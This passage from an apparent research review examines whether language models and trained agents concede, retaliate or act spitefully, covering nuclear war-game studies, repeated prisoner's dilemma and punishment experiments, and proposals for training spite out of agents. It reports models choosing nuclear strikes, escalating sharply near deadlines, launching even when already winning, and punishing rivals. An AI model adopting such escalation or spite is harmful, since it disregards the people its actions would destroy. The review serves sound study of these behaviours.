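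The pricing programs are a reason to doubt that training produces lasting goals, at least in simple systems. If their high prices had come from a stable disposition to cooperate and punish, that disposition should have survived a change of partner, and mostly it didn't. But these programs were lookup tables, which can't carry a lesson from one situation to another as a large neural network can, so their failure to generalize is weak evidence about more capable systems.

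People are the one clear case of a long selection process producing agents with goals. Macé and colleagues note that people rarely have a general wish to do others serious harm regardless of what those others have done. The desire to punish wrongdoers is nearly universal. If training works at all similarly, it is less likely to produce a program that attacks everyone than one that behaves well until it believes another player has cheated it. Developers who test only ordinary behavior would miss the second kind.

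## Whether language models concede in simulated crises

A language model has usually had no training in the game that researchers give it, unlike a pricing program, which has played its market thousands of times before anyone tests it. The model has learned from text that people wrote, and developers have then tuned its answers. It reads the rules in words and replies with a move and, if asked, its reasons. Those reasons are useful evidence, though they may not be what produced the move.

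Researchers were putting language models into war games by 2024. Rivera and colleagues had five models run countries in a simulated world. All five escalated at first, and most of them sometimes chose violent or nuclear actions, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts. Neither experiment looked separately at players who were losing.

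### A nuclear crisis between two models

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, addressed that question more directly. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers resembling the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

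On every turn, each model assesses the situation, predicts the rival's next move, announces a move of its own and then chooses one, which needn't match the announcement. Both sides choose at the same time from 30 descriptions, which run from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the rival's capital and cities. Each description has a number that isn't shown to the models. Complete surrender is −95, a return to pre-crisis positions is 0, a full conventional assault is 80, a single battlefield nuclear strike is 450 and all-out nuclear war is 1,000.

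The side whose move has the higher number takes territory roughly in proportion to the gap between the two numbers, and a lead of 5 points wins the game outright. If the rival launches a full assault, at 80, a model that withdraws to its starting position, at 0, faces a gap of 80, and one that offers a symbolic concession, at −5, faces a gap of 85. Milder moves spare troops on both sides, but the side with more territory wins, so the scoring gives a loser no reward for stopping.

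The game also includes accidents. Once a side announces that it is considering nuclear weapons (125) or does anything more severe, there is a 5 to 15 percent chance that the game replaces its move with one that is one to three steps higher. Only that side learns that the move was an accident.

No model chose any of the eight options below zero, not even the symbolic gesture. The mildest move the models made was returning to pre-crisis positions, which they chose 45 times (6.9 percent of the time). When they de-escalated, they used less force but made no concessions to the rival.

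Whether the models ever conceded depends partly on how this move is labelled. Some of those 45 moves may have been concessions in the ordinary sense, because an army that has taken ground and returns to where it started has given something up. Others clearly weren't, such as the one Claude opened a game with, before it had anything to give back.

A losing model could also keep playing without conceding or using nuclear weapons. When GPT-5.2 played itself, one side slowly lost territory for 40 turns, and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

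### What the deadlines changed

Nine of the games had no time limit except a maximum of 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline between turns 12 and 20, when the side holding more territory would win. GPT-5.2 played very differently in the two groups.

| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Games won against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Average move | 78 | 200 |
| Median of the highest level it reached in each game | 175 | 900 |
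| Times it reached 450 or above, counting both sides when it played itself | 1 of 6 | 8 of 8 |

The other two models' average moves hardly changed with deadlines, going from 187 to 198 for Claude and from 183 to 180 for Gemini. Claude's win rate fell from 100 percent to 33 percent, but half of its games were against GPT-5.2, which it beat 3–0 without deadlines and lost to 3–0 with them.

In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 was competing for mineral deposits and was behind on the last turn. It wrote that there was "no future turn to recover" and that the alternative to using nuclear weapons was "certain strategic defeat". It ordered a single battlefield nuclear strike and won.

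Accidents make these results look more extreme than the model's choices were. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war (1,000) twice, both times by accident, after choosing a final nuclear warning (950) in one game and a series of battlefield strikes (725) in the other. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, on the fourth turn of a game. GPT-5.2's highest levels in its eight deadline games were 450, 725, 725, 850, 950, 950, 1,000 and 1,000. Replacing the two accidental 1,000s with the moves it chose lowers the median from 900 to about 788, which is still far above 175. Both accidental exchanges annihilated Gemini, so luck may also have raised GPT-5.2's win rate.

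The samples are small. If deadlines made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 0 of 4 against 6 of 8 would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time. A difference at least as large as the one in how often GPT-5.2 reached 450 would occur by chance only about 0.3 percent of the time, although this figure treats the two sides as independent when GPT-5.2 played itself.

A more serious problem is that the games with deadlines also had different stories from the games without them. Those with deadlines were about a mineral race, an expected first strike, a threat to the regime and a military standoff, while the others were about alliances and shifts in world power. Payne admits that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories. He does mention that GPT-5.2 de-escalated in early rounds of the first-strike story in which nobody enforced the deadline. This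 suggests that the deadline mattered and not only the story, but he doesn't say how many such rounds there were.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) varied the time limit in one game. Four models played 80 games in each version. With no known end, 65 percent of the games ended in war. When the models knew the game would last exactly ten periods, all 80 games did. Letting the models communicate reduced the figure to 42.5 percent. This is good evidence that a known end makes language models more aggressive. It doesn't show that losing plays a part, because a known end also removes a winning player's reason to keep the peace.

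Knowing which turn is the last doesn't always lead a losing model to gamble, either. The models in Payne's open-ended games knew about the 40-turn maximum, and two games got that far. In one, the losing copy of GPT-5.2 did not gamble on the last turn. In the other, Claude described its position as catastrophic, jumped to threatening the rival's cities on turn 40, and won. GPT-5.2 may have held back partly because turn 40 had no consequence as definite as the one in the mineral story, where it was told that being behind at the deadline meant losing everything.

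### Whether 95 percent of the games saw nuclear weapons used

Most news reports of the study led with a single number. Common Dreams, for example, reported that the models decided to deploy nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the scenarios. The paper gives that figure for two different things. Its overview of the results says that both sides at least made nuclear signals in 95 percent of games and that crossing the threshold of battlefield use was "less common", but a later section says that 95 percent of games saw battlefield use. skyresearch, in *Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?*, points out the same mismatch in the university's press release, where the headline refers to signaling and the text refers to use.

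The paper's tables show that both figures could be right, because one counts players and the other counts games in which either side reached 450 or above. Each model played 14 times, counting both sides when it played itself. Claude reached 450 or above in 12 of these, Gemini in 11 and GPT-5.2 in 9, for a total of 32 out of 42, or 76 percent. If both sides did so in 12 games and only one side did in 8 others, then at least one side did in 20 of the 21 games, or 95 percent. The exception would be the game that GPT-5.2 played against itself.

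But a score above 450 doesn't always mean that a nuclear weapon was used, because the scale also places two threats there, the threat to destroy cities (850) and the final warning (950). According to an appendix, models made such threats three times when no one had used a nuclear weapon. If this happened in three different games and no strike followed, nuclear weapons were used in 17 of 21 games, or 81 percent.

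Some of the remaining cases may be accidents. Accidents occurred 46 times across 18 of the games, and each one made the move more escalatory. A LessWrong post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that the paper's charts count these accidents as the models' behavior without marking them. It also notes that even the most aggressive model chose a battlefield strike or a more escalatory move in at most 11 percent of its moves.

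At least one side used nuclear weapons in most of the games, probably in more than four out of five, but seldom on any given turn. Correcting the figure doesn't change the finding about concessions.

### What the models read about losing

Payne suggests two reasons why no model conceded. Training may have taught the models to escalate but not to give in, or they may treat any concession as a disaster for their reputation. The stories the models read suggest a simpler reason.

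| Crisis | Deadline | What the story said about losing or backing down |
|---|---|---|
| Alliance test | None | Allies would defect to the rival at any sign of weakness |
| Power transition (two versions) | None | The declining power would face challenges around the world, and the rising one would remain subordinate |
| Mineral race | 15 turns | The side with less territory would get nothing |
| First strike | 15 turns | The side that hesitated would face annihilation, and success required "decisive nuclear action" |
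| Threat to the regime | 20 turns | The leaders would face prison or execution, and the nation would lose its independence |
| Standoff | 12 turns | Failure would be a major strategic defeat and would embolden the rival |

None of the stories includes any benefit from conceding. A person who took these instructions seriously wouldn't concede either, at least while there was any chance of winning. Since the scoring also penalizes every mild move, the lack of concessions is very weak evidence of what these models would do in a crisis where backing down was merely unpleasant.

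The stories also weaken the evidence for the reputation view, because they may have prompted the models' constant references to credibility. In one game against itself, Claude explained a large escalation by saying that if it backed down, "every rival worldwide" would see that pressure worked. But its instructions had already told it that the world was watching. Gemini described its own unpredictability as a strategic asset, and the profile of one of the two leaders describes him as unpredictable.

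Payne answers that each model kept its own style whichever country it led, so the instructions can't have determined everything. This is a good argument about the differences between the models, but the instructions could still explain what they had in common, because each model had a reason not to back down whichever country it led.

The timing also counts against reputation as an explanation, at least for GPT-5.2, which saved some of its biggest escalations for the last turns. Payne says that it exploited a reputation for restraint to surprise its rival, but in his main example it announced on the last turn the same series of strikes that it then chose, so there is little sign of a plan to deceive. After an accident, the easiest way for a model to calm things down without looking weak was to tell its rival that it hadn't meant to escalate. No model did this, although the instructions suggested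 considering it.

The view that GPT-5.2 had little left to lose fits its behavior much better, since a losing player whose losses are capped should gamble late. The mineral race capped losses by making a narrow defeat as bad as a total one. The scoring also capped them in every game with a deadline, because it didn't penalize the loser for destroyed cities.

GPT-5.2 didn't act entirely like a loser interested only in winning. With the cap in place, such a player should choose whichever move takes the most ground, even if it destroys everything, but GPT-5.2 stopped short of that every time. In its orders for the series of strikes, it specified military targets and said that it was avoiding population centers. It never saw the numbers, so it may not have known how much more ground a bigger attack would win. Payne thinks that training on human ratings gave the model a preference for restraint,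 which a deadline can override but not remove. This is plausible, but he has no access to OpenAI's training data, and the model may have been restrained for other reasons.

Hostility is difficult to test in this game because it has no move that hurts the rival without gaining the player any ground. A selfish player and a spiteful one would therefore make the same moves, as with the programs trained only to win or lose. Gemini came closest to sounding spiteful in the mineral race, when it threatened the rival's cities and wrote, "we either win together or perish together." But a threat like that is also a way of trying to win. The game can't be used to test frustration either, because the models predicted their rivals' moves but not how well they themselves would do.

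The main alternative explanation is that the refusal to concede comes from the training text rather than the instructions. Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, with much less on how to end a war or tolerate a defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons and share their real views in private, where models can't learn from them. If this is the cause, models should refuse to concede even when the instructions are neutral. Researchers could test this by running the same game with a story in which backing down has only minor consequences, and with scoring that deducts points for damage. Payne made neither change, so his results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

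Panda and Reddie also say that such games provide evidence about language models and not about people. Payne's study had no human players, so it can't show that the models were more willing to use nuclear weapons than people would be in the same game. Students given the same instructions and playing for points, with nobody's life at stake, might well use them too.

### Changing the question

A larger study from August 2026 asked models for advice instead of having them compete. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 76 crises involving a nuclear-armed state and asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, to recommend one of five responses: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The models answered every version of every question five times.

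The models chose one of the two nuclear responses, nearly always the threat, between 8 and 23 percent of the time, depending on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rates of recommending both nuclear use (1.9 percent of its answers) and no escalation (58 percent). These models seem far more cautious than Payne's, but the comparison is loose. They made a single recommendation each time and the scoring didn't reward them for force, while Payne's models had a dozen or more turns in which to reach a high level. Recommending "no escalation" also isn't a concession, since a state can decline to escalate without giving anything up.

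When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the crisis threatened the state's survival and that a nuclear strike was a possible response, three of the eight models chose nuclear responses more often. Payne's first-strike and regime stories included both ideas, so his instructions probably had a similar effect, though it may not have been large for every model. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear responses most often when they were advising North Korea. One reading is that a model partly recommends what it expects the leaders of the country it is advising to do. If so, telling a model that it leads a proud and unpredictable superpower would itself affect the model's choices.

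The answers also varied a lot when just the order of the options changed. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the crisis questions. Payne played each of his games once, so a second tournament might have been quite different in its details.

### Accepting defeat in Japanese

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), also from August 2026, comes closest to showing a model accept defeat. It tests nine models on the last round of a ten-round board game in which one player is losing, and it varies how badly. Two countries compete for a resource, and only the model's side has nuclear weapons. The model chooses a level of pressure from 0 (pass) to 10 (launch). Launching destroys the rival and wins the game, with no possibility of retaliation. The instructions say that the country's leaders expect to win, and they don't mention civilians or ethics.

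In the losing version, the model's side has 10 percent of the resource and the rival has 55, so the model's side can win only by launching. In the winning version, the figures are reversed, and the model's side will win whatever it does. For five of the models, the table gives the percentage of 30 runs in which each launched, first with English instructions and then with Japanese.

| Model | Losing | Level | Winning |
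|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90 / 43 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97 / 90 | 93 / 17 | 40 / 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 / 0 | 33 / 0 | 7 / 0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 53 / 13 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 93 | 100 / 97 |

The other four models launched in at least 79 percent of the English runs in every version.

In English, Opus launched in nearly every run when that was the only way to win and never otherwise, as someone with little left to lose would. GPT-5.2 launched every time in English, even when it had already won. It was much more cautious in Payne's open-ended games, and the most likely reason for the difference is that the rival here couldn't hit back. If so, its caution in Payne's games may have been partly a response to the risk of retaliation rather than a general reluctance to do harm.

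When the winning side launches, it destroys a country for almost no gain. This could be spite, but Sonnet's stated reason was that launching removed all uncertainty. If that was the real reason, the model gave the harm no weight and did not launch in order to cause it. Launching carried no penalty, so the experiment can't distinguish indifference to harm from spite. Touchent could test this by adding a penalty for launching and seeing which models still launched.

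The clearest cases of a model accepting defeat are in the losing column. Haiku declined to launch in 90 percent of its English runs. Opus declined in 57 percent of its Japanese runs, where 80 percent of its answers contained the Japanese word for defeat. The English word appeared in 3 percent of answers in the English runs. In one of the Japanese answers, Opus wrote that a nation that chooses genocide in order to win doesn't deserve to. It accepted that it would lose, but still chose level 8, the highest level of conventional force.

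Switching to Japanese had little effect on the models that launched almost every time in English, and other languages sometimes made models launch more often. Opus never launched from a level position in English but did in 30 percent of the Portuguese runs. Gemini Pro launched from a winning position in 53 percent of the English runs and all of the French ones.

Touchent then separated the language of the instructions from the language of the reasoning, using Sonnet in the winning position. With English instructions, Sonnet launched in 93 percent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 percent when told to reason in Japanese. With Japanese instructions, the rates were 80 and 7 percent. The reasoning language therefore mattered more than the instruction language, and a poor translation can't explain the drop from 93 to 37 percent because both conditions used the same English instructions.

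Sonnet's 93 percent launch rate is surprising because it had launched in only 40 percent of runs with the same English instructions and no order about how to reason. Adding an instruction to write out all its analysis in English more than doubled the launch rate, although that instruction contained nothing about the crisis.

Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons dwells more on their victims, and that a model reasoning in Japanese draws on that writing. Sonnet's 30 English answers in the winning position offer some support. Of the 13 that used moral words such as "civilians", one ended in a launch, compared with 11 of the 17 that did not. But Touchent chose the list of words after reading the answers. The model also produces its reasons and its move together, so the moral words may not have caused the decision.

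## How language models respond to a defection or a loss in repeated play

The two sides in Payne's crises were fighting over one prize, so a model had little chance to make peace after an attack. Researchers mostly use the repeated prisoner's dilemma to test whether models hold a defection against a rival. In that game, both players can gain by resuming cooperation.

The prisoner's dilemma has a drawback as a test of spite. Defecting always earns more within a single round, so a model loses nothing in that round by retaliating and has to accept a lower payoff to forgive. Defecting after a betrayal therefore doesn't show that a model would sacrifice its own payoff to hurt another player.

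### A rival that defects once

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 play ten rounds against a simple program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. Each player got 8 for mutual cooperation and 5 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 10 and the other player 0. GPT-4 never cooperated again after the first defection. The researchers reordered and relabelled the options, added cover stories and lengthened the game, and GPT-4 still rarely went back to cooperating.

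The researchers call GPT-4 unforgiving because it defected in all nine rounds after the program's single defection, but defecting also earned more points. The program would have cooperated whatever GPT-4 did, so nine rounds of defection earned 90 points and nine rounds of cooperation would have earned 72. A player with a grudge would therefore have made the same moves as a player exploiting an easy victim. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance that the other player would defect once and then cooperate, it defected in all ten rounds. This looks more like exploitation than anger, because if frustration drove the retaliation, a loss that GPT-4 had been told to expect should have produced less of it.

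A different hint had the opposite effect. When GPT-4 was told that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it went back to cooperating, from the third round according to the 2023 preprint of *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*. People also forgive more readily when they know that others can make mistakes. A player who judges a rival by its intentions would behave this way, but so would one who cares only about its own score, since a rival who defected by accident is probably worth cooperating with. The hint may also simply have cued GPT-4 to give the answer the researchers were looking for.

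How much models cooperate depends strongly on their instructions. In *GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (2023), two GPT players told to care about fairness cooperated nearly 100 percent of the time over five rounds, while two told to be selfish cooperated less than 10 percent of the time. The fairness instruction was better at preventing mutual defection than at restoring cooperation, since both kinds of players rarely cooperated again after both had defected in a round.

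### How often models forgive

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, measured forgiveness in a larger set of games. They ran seven tournaments in which language models, small even for 2025, played each other and programs such as tit-for-tat. The payoffs were the same as in earlier sections (3, 1, 5 and 0). Each match had a fixed chance of ending after every round, and the models knew that chance. The table gives the percentage of the time that a model cooperated in the round after it had cooperated and its rival had defected.

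| Tournament | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent chance of ending | 15.5 | 3.4 | Not entered |
| 25 percent chance of ending | 18.5 | 1.7 | Not entered |
| 75 percent chance of ending | 16.7 | 0 | Not entered |
| 10 percent, with a random player added in each phase | 23.4 | 11.0 | Not entered |
| 10 percent, mainly language models | 47.3 | 9.1 | 62.6 |

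In nearly every case, the models cooperated at least 98 percent of the time after mutual cooperation, so most of these defections were responses to the rival's moves. The exception is Gemini in games with a 75 percent chance of ending. It also defected after mutual cooperation, so its zero there doesn't show whether it was retaliating.

Whether forgiving is worthwhile depends on the rival and on how long the match is likely to last. One of the programs, "suspicious tit-for-tat", defects in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Suppose a model has just lost the first round to it, and the match has a 10 percent chance of ending after each round. If the model cooperates from then on, it can expect 30 more points. If it copies the program's last move instead, the two take turns exploiting each other and the model can expect about 26. Against a rival that always defects,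 forgiving once loses the model 1 point. A single attempt is therefore worthwhile if more than about one rival in five would reciprocate. If the chance of ending is 75 percent, forgiving isn't worthwhile even against suspicious tit-for-tat.

Gemini's figures fall as matches get shorter, as this calculation suggests, though 3.4 percent is low for a long match. GPT-4o mini's figures hardly change. In the 75 percent tournament it kept cooperating with almost everyone and the selection rule soon eliminated it, but it still defected in about five of the six cases where a rival had just exploited it. It seems to have followed a rule for answering defections that did not take into account whether the match would last long enough for the answer to matter.

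Payne and Alloui-Cros treat these rates as the "fingerprints" of each model, but the last row suggests that the rates also depend on the rivals. GPT-4o mini forgave three times as often in that row as in the first, with the same instructions and the same chance of the match ending, but different rivals. They also write that Gemini learned to forgive random defections in the tournament with the extra random player. Gemini saw only the history of its current match, so it can't have learned this from the tournament as a whole. More likely, the average changed because it included more matches against rivals whose defections didn't form a pattern.

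The models also gave a reason for each of their almost 32,000 moves. In one that Payne and Alloui-Cros quote, an OpenAI model wrote that its rival had defected eight times out of ten and that it would defect to avoid being exploited. Two other models classified a tenth of the reasons, checking for references to the length of the game and the rival's strategy but not for a wish to harm the rival. So the study shows that models retaliate, some more than others, but it can't show whether they did so to harm their rivals.

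It would help to compare the models with people playing the same games. In *Nicer Than Humans* (2024), the older models Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people had in earlier experiments, but average cooperation doesn't show how a model responds to a betrayal. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani compare models with ten people. They define retaliation and forgiveness precisely but report those scores only for the classical programs, not for the models or the people. They also conclude that people cooperated more than the model after a rival changed its strategy, but their table gives 62.3 percent for people and 66.8 percent for the model. With only ten participants, the study is weak evidence for either result.

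### Punishment that costs something

A public-goods game with punishment avoids the drawback of the prisoner's dilemma, because a player must pay to hit back. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) ran such a game with six of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Four copies of a model played ten rounds. In each round, each copy received 20 tokens and decided how many to put in a shared pot, where each token returned 0.4 to every player. Players could then pay 1 token to take 3 from another player.

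For each size of model, Teo compared how much punishment a player received in one round with how much it dealt out in the next. The correlations were close to zero, ranging from −0.13 to +0.12. In Nikiforakis's experiment, by contrast, people retaliated after about a quarter of punishments. Teo concludes that the models don't carry retaliation from one round to the next.

The experiment could hardly have found anything but a correlation near zero, which even a very vengeful player would produce with no memory of being punished. Teo prints the instructions in full, and a model deciding whom to punish is shown only what each player put in the pot that round, not whether anyone punished it earlier. Punishment is also anonymous under the instructions, so even a model told that it had been punished couldn't have aimed at the right player.

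Another problem is that the program that turned the models' written answers into numbers recorded a zero whenever it couldn't read an answer. Random zeros would usually weaken a correlation, although Teo thinks they hardly affect the correlations here.

At three of the six model sizes, the models punished players more for contributing more. Envy or a dislike of inequality wouldn't explain this, because everyone gets the same amount from the pot, so the player who put in the most ends the round with the least. Simple spite wouldn't explain it either, since a punishment token takes away 3 from any victim. Revenge can't explain all of it, because at two of these sizes the pattern was already there in the first round, before anyone had been punished. At the third size, 7 billion parameters, the first-round pattern was the reverse. Perhaps small models given a list of numbers tend to answer a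 larger number with a larger number. The largest model punished low contributors instead, as cooperative people usually do.

Punishment also lowered the models' final contributions by between 0.25 and 2.3 tokens, whereas it raises people's by about 12. This result makes sense if the models never learned that they had been punished, and it is another reason not to read the near-zero correlations as a sign that the models are forgiving.

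### A staged betrayal

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, tested retaliation more directly by taking over one player mid-game. Two agents running on Gemini Pro each chose how much to produce, and an agent that produced *x* earned *x*(15 − *X*), where *X* was their total output. If both produce 5, each earns 25 and neither can gain by changing its output alone. If both produce 3.75, each earns about 28. The agents started at 5 and had reached 3.75 by the fifth round.

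The researchers then made one agent produce 5.625, and the other responded by producing 5. If it expected the rival to stay at 5.625, its most profitable output was about 4.69. By choosing 5, it gave up roughly 0.1 of its own profit to lower the rival's by 1.8. A spite coefficient of 0.1 would be enough to produce this choice. But both agents had also started at 5, so this one may have gone back to its old output once cooperation had failed.

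Yao and colleagues then made the rival cut its output to 2.5, and the other agent returned to 3.75. It could have exploited the cut by producing 6.25, which would have earned it 39 instead of 33. They describe this as retaliation followed by forgiveness, but the forgiveness came only after the rival made a large concession. They don't report what happens if a rival only returns to 3.75 or keeps overproducing.

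It's also unclear how much of the retaliation came from the agents' instructions. The instructions printed for the paper's other game tell an agent to match a rival that cooperates and to punish one that exploits it "by bidding high in the next round". If the agents in this test had similar advice, they had been told to punish for one round.

The agents' behavior at the end of the game is a better clue to their motive, and it points more to a wish to protect future cooperation than to spite. In the last round, an agent dropped its restraint and chose the most profitable output. According to Yao and colleagues, the agents also gave up punishment at that point in their written reasoning, because it could no longer bring any benefit.

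### Apologies and compensation

The most recent of these studies uses much stronger models. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of identical models the result of a prisoner's dilemma that they hadn't played. Each model decided whether to apologize, saw what the other had decided, and then chose its next move. Payoffs were penalties. In the standard version, each player lost 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected, while a lone defector lost nothing and its victim lost 10.

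The table shows how often each player cooperated after the first player had apologized. The two middle columns cover cases where only the first player had defected, and the last two cover cases where both had.

| Percent cooperating next | Offender | Victim | First player, both defected | Second player, both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73 | 76 | 79 | 87 |
| GPT-5.5 | 96 | 66 | 100 | 100 |
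| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99 | 46 | 99 | 100 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48 | 21 | 49 | 50 |

For every model, the second player cooperated less often if it had been the only one harmed. This is the best evidence here that models respond to being harmed and not only to the chance of profit. Defecting was equally tempting after mutual defection, but GPT-5.5 and Gemini almost never did it then. The rival had defected in both situations, so a player that only feared being exploited again should have been about as wary in both.

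There are more mundane explanations, however. After mutual defection both players usually apologized, and two apologies may make cooperation look safer than one. A victim may also have defected because it thought it was its turn to exploit the other player. In one of the three sets of penalties, players lost 5 each when both cooperated, and would also lose 5 each on average if they took turns exploiting each other. In one message, Claude said that it had defected to balance things out after the previous round. A player that defects for this reason harms its rival only to even the score.

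In a second experiment, offenders could also compensate the victim by taking over some of the victim's penalty. GPT-5.5 did so in 29 of 30 cases and Gemini in 8 of 30, and the victim then cooperated every time. Gemini's transfers averaged 5 points, exactly the amount needed to even out penalties of 10 for the victim and 0 for the offender. This fits the idea that victims retaliate less once the score is even. But the models chose when to compensate, so the cases with compensation may have differed in other ways. The transfers also didn't change any final score, because the experiment ended after the next move.

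The other two models, Claude and Mistral, don't fit the pattern. Victims cooperated in only 43 percent of cases where Claude paid compensation and 3 percent where Mistral did. For Claude, mutual cooperation was less common with compensation (21 percent) than with a plain apology (56 percent).

Some of this behavior may come from confusion. The instructions called defection "Option A" and cooperation "Option B", and Claude sometimes proposed that both players cooperate by choosing Option A. A model that mixes up the labels will look vengeful or insincere when it is trying to cooperate. Oddly, Mistral apologized even when it had cooperated and its rival had defected, and in all 30 trials without earlier history, both players then defected.

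Claude's apologies also depended on the previous round. After exploiting its rival, Claude apologized about 70 percent of the time if both players had apologized in the round before, but 23 percent of the time if only Claude had. This is a kind of reciprocity, though withholding an apology harms nobody.

### What the motive might be

Reputation, or at least the wish to protect future cooperation, fits these results better than the other three explanations. Yao's agents stopped punishing when it had no further use, and Gemini 2.5 Flash forgave less when there was less future cooperation to win back. In one of Ufeoshi's examples, a Gemini agent tried to deter its rival from defecting again by warning that it would have to start defecting too.

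But a model could also produce most of this behavior without any purpose, by following a familiar rule such as answering defection with defection. Payne and Alloui-Cros disagree, arguing that uncertain match lengths and unfamiliar rivals make memorized answers less useful. This is a good argument about winning a tournament, but tit-for-tat is easy to follow whatever the length of the match. GPT-4o mini seems to follow a rule of this kind, since its play did not depend on the horizon. So does the largest Qwen model, which usually contributed its normal amount even when Teo told it that the round was the last.

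The evidence for spite is very weak. In most of these games, retaliation also raised the retaliator's payoff. The exceptions are a single staged betrayal and some small models that punished the wrong players. The last round of a game with costly punishment would be a good test for spite, provided the players know who harmed them.

To test whether frustration explains retaliation, researchers would have to ask a model what it expects before the rival moves, then compare its responses to surprising and expected defections. Akata's team has already used such predictions to improve coordination, and Teo has used them to study how models reason about others, but no one has yet related them to retaliation. The closest thing to a test is GPT-4's refusal to cooperate with a rival whose one defection it had been told about, which counts mildly against the frustration view.

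In all of these games, an exploited model can still earn as much as anyone in the remaining rounds, so the idea that a loser has little left to lose doesn't really apply. The model also can't take a disastrous gamble at someone else's expense, and it hasn't put its own resources into a failing project that it might be reluctant to abandon. A model could be quick to forgive a lost round and still behave recklessly when about to lose everything, as GPT-5.2 sometimes did in Payne's games with deadlines.

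A one-off prompt is an even weaker test of how a model responds to defeat. Ufeoshi's models read that they had been exploited, but they hadn't chosen the move that exposed them or built up any cooperation for the rival to betray. One reply also can't show whether a conflict would escalate or die out, because that depends on how the two sides respond to each other over repeated rounds.

Teo's results show that a model's single answer can be a poor guide to how it plays over repeated rounds. When told what the others would contribute and asked for its own contribution, the largest Qwen model matched them about as closely as cooperative people do. But over ten rounds of play, people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, while those of models this size rose by about 0.15.

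## Whether spite can be reduced without losing deterrence

Suppose a developer finds that its agent will accept a loss to hurt whoever beats it. Macé and colleagues would like training to remove this spite. The objection is that spite can be useful, because a rival who knows about it has a reason to treat the agent well and would probably offer worse terms to an agent known never to retaliate.

Macé and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They worry that removing spite could get an agent worse deals, which would be bad for people too if the agent shares human values. But they expect the effect to be small because most rivals won't react. A rival may not know enough about the agent's preferences to notice the change, or may already have committed to a demand. Macé and colleagues also think removing spite would matter most in agents whose developers failed to give them the right goals,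 and people have no reason to want better deals for those agents.

### What the agent would lose

In an ultimatum game over 10 units, the earlier formula implies that a responder with a spite coefficient of 0.3 refuses any offer below 3, while a selfish responder accepts any offer above zero. Each responder's payoff depends on the proposer.

| Proposer | Spiteful responder gets | Selfish responder gets |
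|---|---|---|
| Knows the responder's preferences | 3 | Almost 0 |
| Can't tell, but thinks spite is common | 3 | 3 |
| Has committed to offering 1 | 0 | 1 |

The second proposer keeps 7 if he offers 3. A tiny offer would leave him nearly 10, but only a selfish responder would accept it, so he makes a tiny offer only if he thinks fewer than 30 percent of responders are spiteful.

Without spite, the responder therefore gets 3 units less from the first proposer and 1 more from the third. It gains overall if it meets the third kind more than three times as often as the first. The 3 units it loses stay with the first proposer, whereas a refusal in the last row destroys all 10. Someone who mainly wants to prevent destructive conflict should prefer the selfish responder whichever proposer it meets.

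The reply that rivals won't notice is plausible when two strangers play each other, but less so when one player is a widely used AI model. If a company runs thousands of copies of the same model, a rival can make low offers to a few and see whether they refuse. The company may also publish what it trains its models to do. Moreover, the second proposer is cautious only because spite is common. One developer can remove spite from its models without affecting his offers, but if enough developers do so, he will start offering almost nothing to everyone.

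An agent can deter rivals without being spiteful, though. If it will meet a rival again, retaliating may gain it more later than it loses now. In a single encounter, it would need a fixed rule, such as refusing any offer below 3. It would adopt the rule because the rule brings better offers, and follow it even when refusing gains nothing. Macé and colleagues say that such rules might be desirable in principle but hard to train. Against the third proposer, an agent loses as much by following the rule as it would by acting out of spite. But an agent that follows the rule has no reason to do more harm than deterrence requires, or harm that no rival could have foreseen.

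### Changes to training

Macé and colleagues suggest several changes but report no experiments on them, so most of the evidence is indirect.

One way to reduce spite is to select agents on their absolute scores. If developers keep the higher-scoring of two agents, the earlier attack, in which an agent loses 1 point to make its opponent lose 3, is worthwhile. Developers could offset this by also rewarding each agent for its opponent's points. The attack stops being worthwhile when the reward reaches 2/3 of a point for each point the opponent earns. At a full point, the method is equivalent to selecting on absolute scores.

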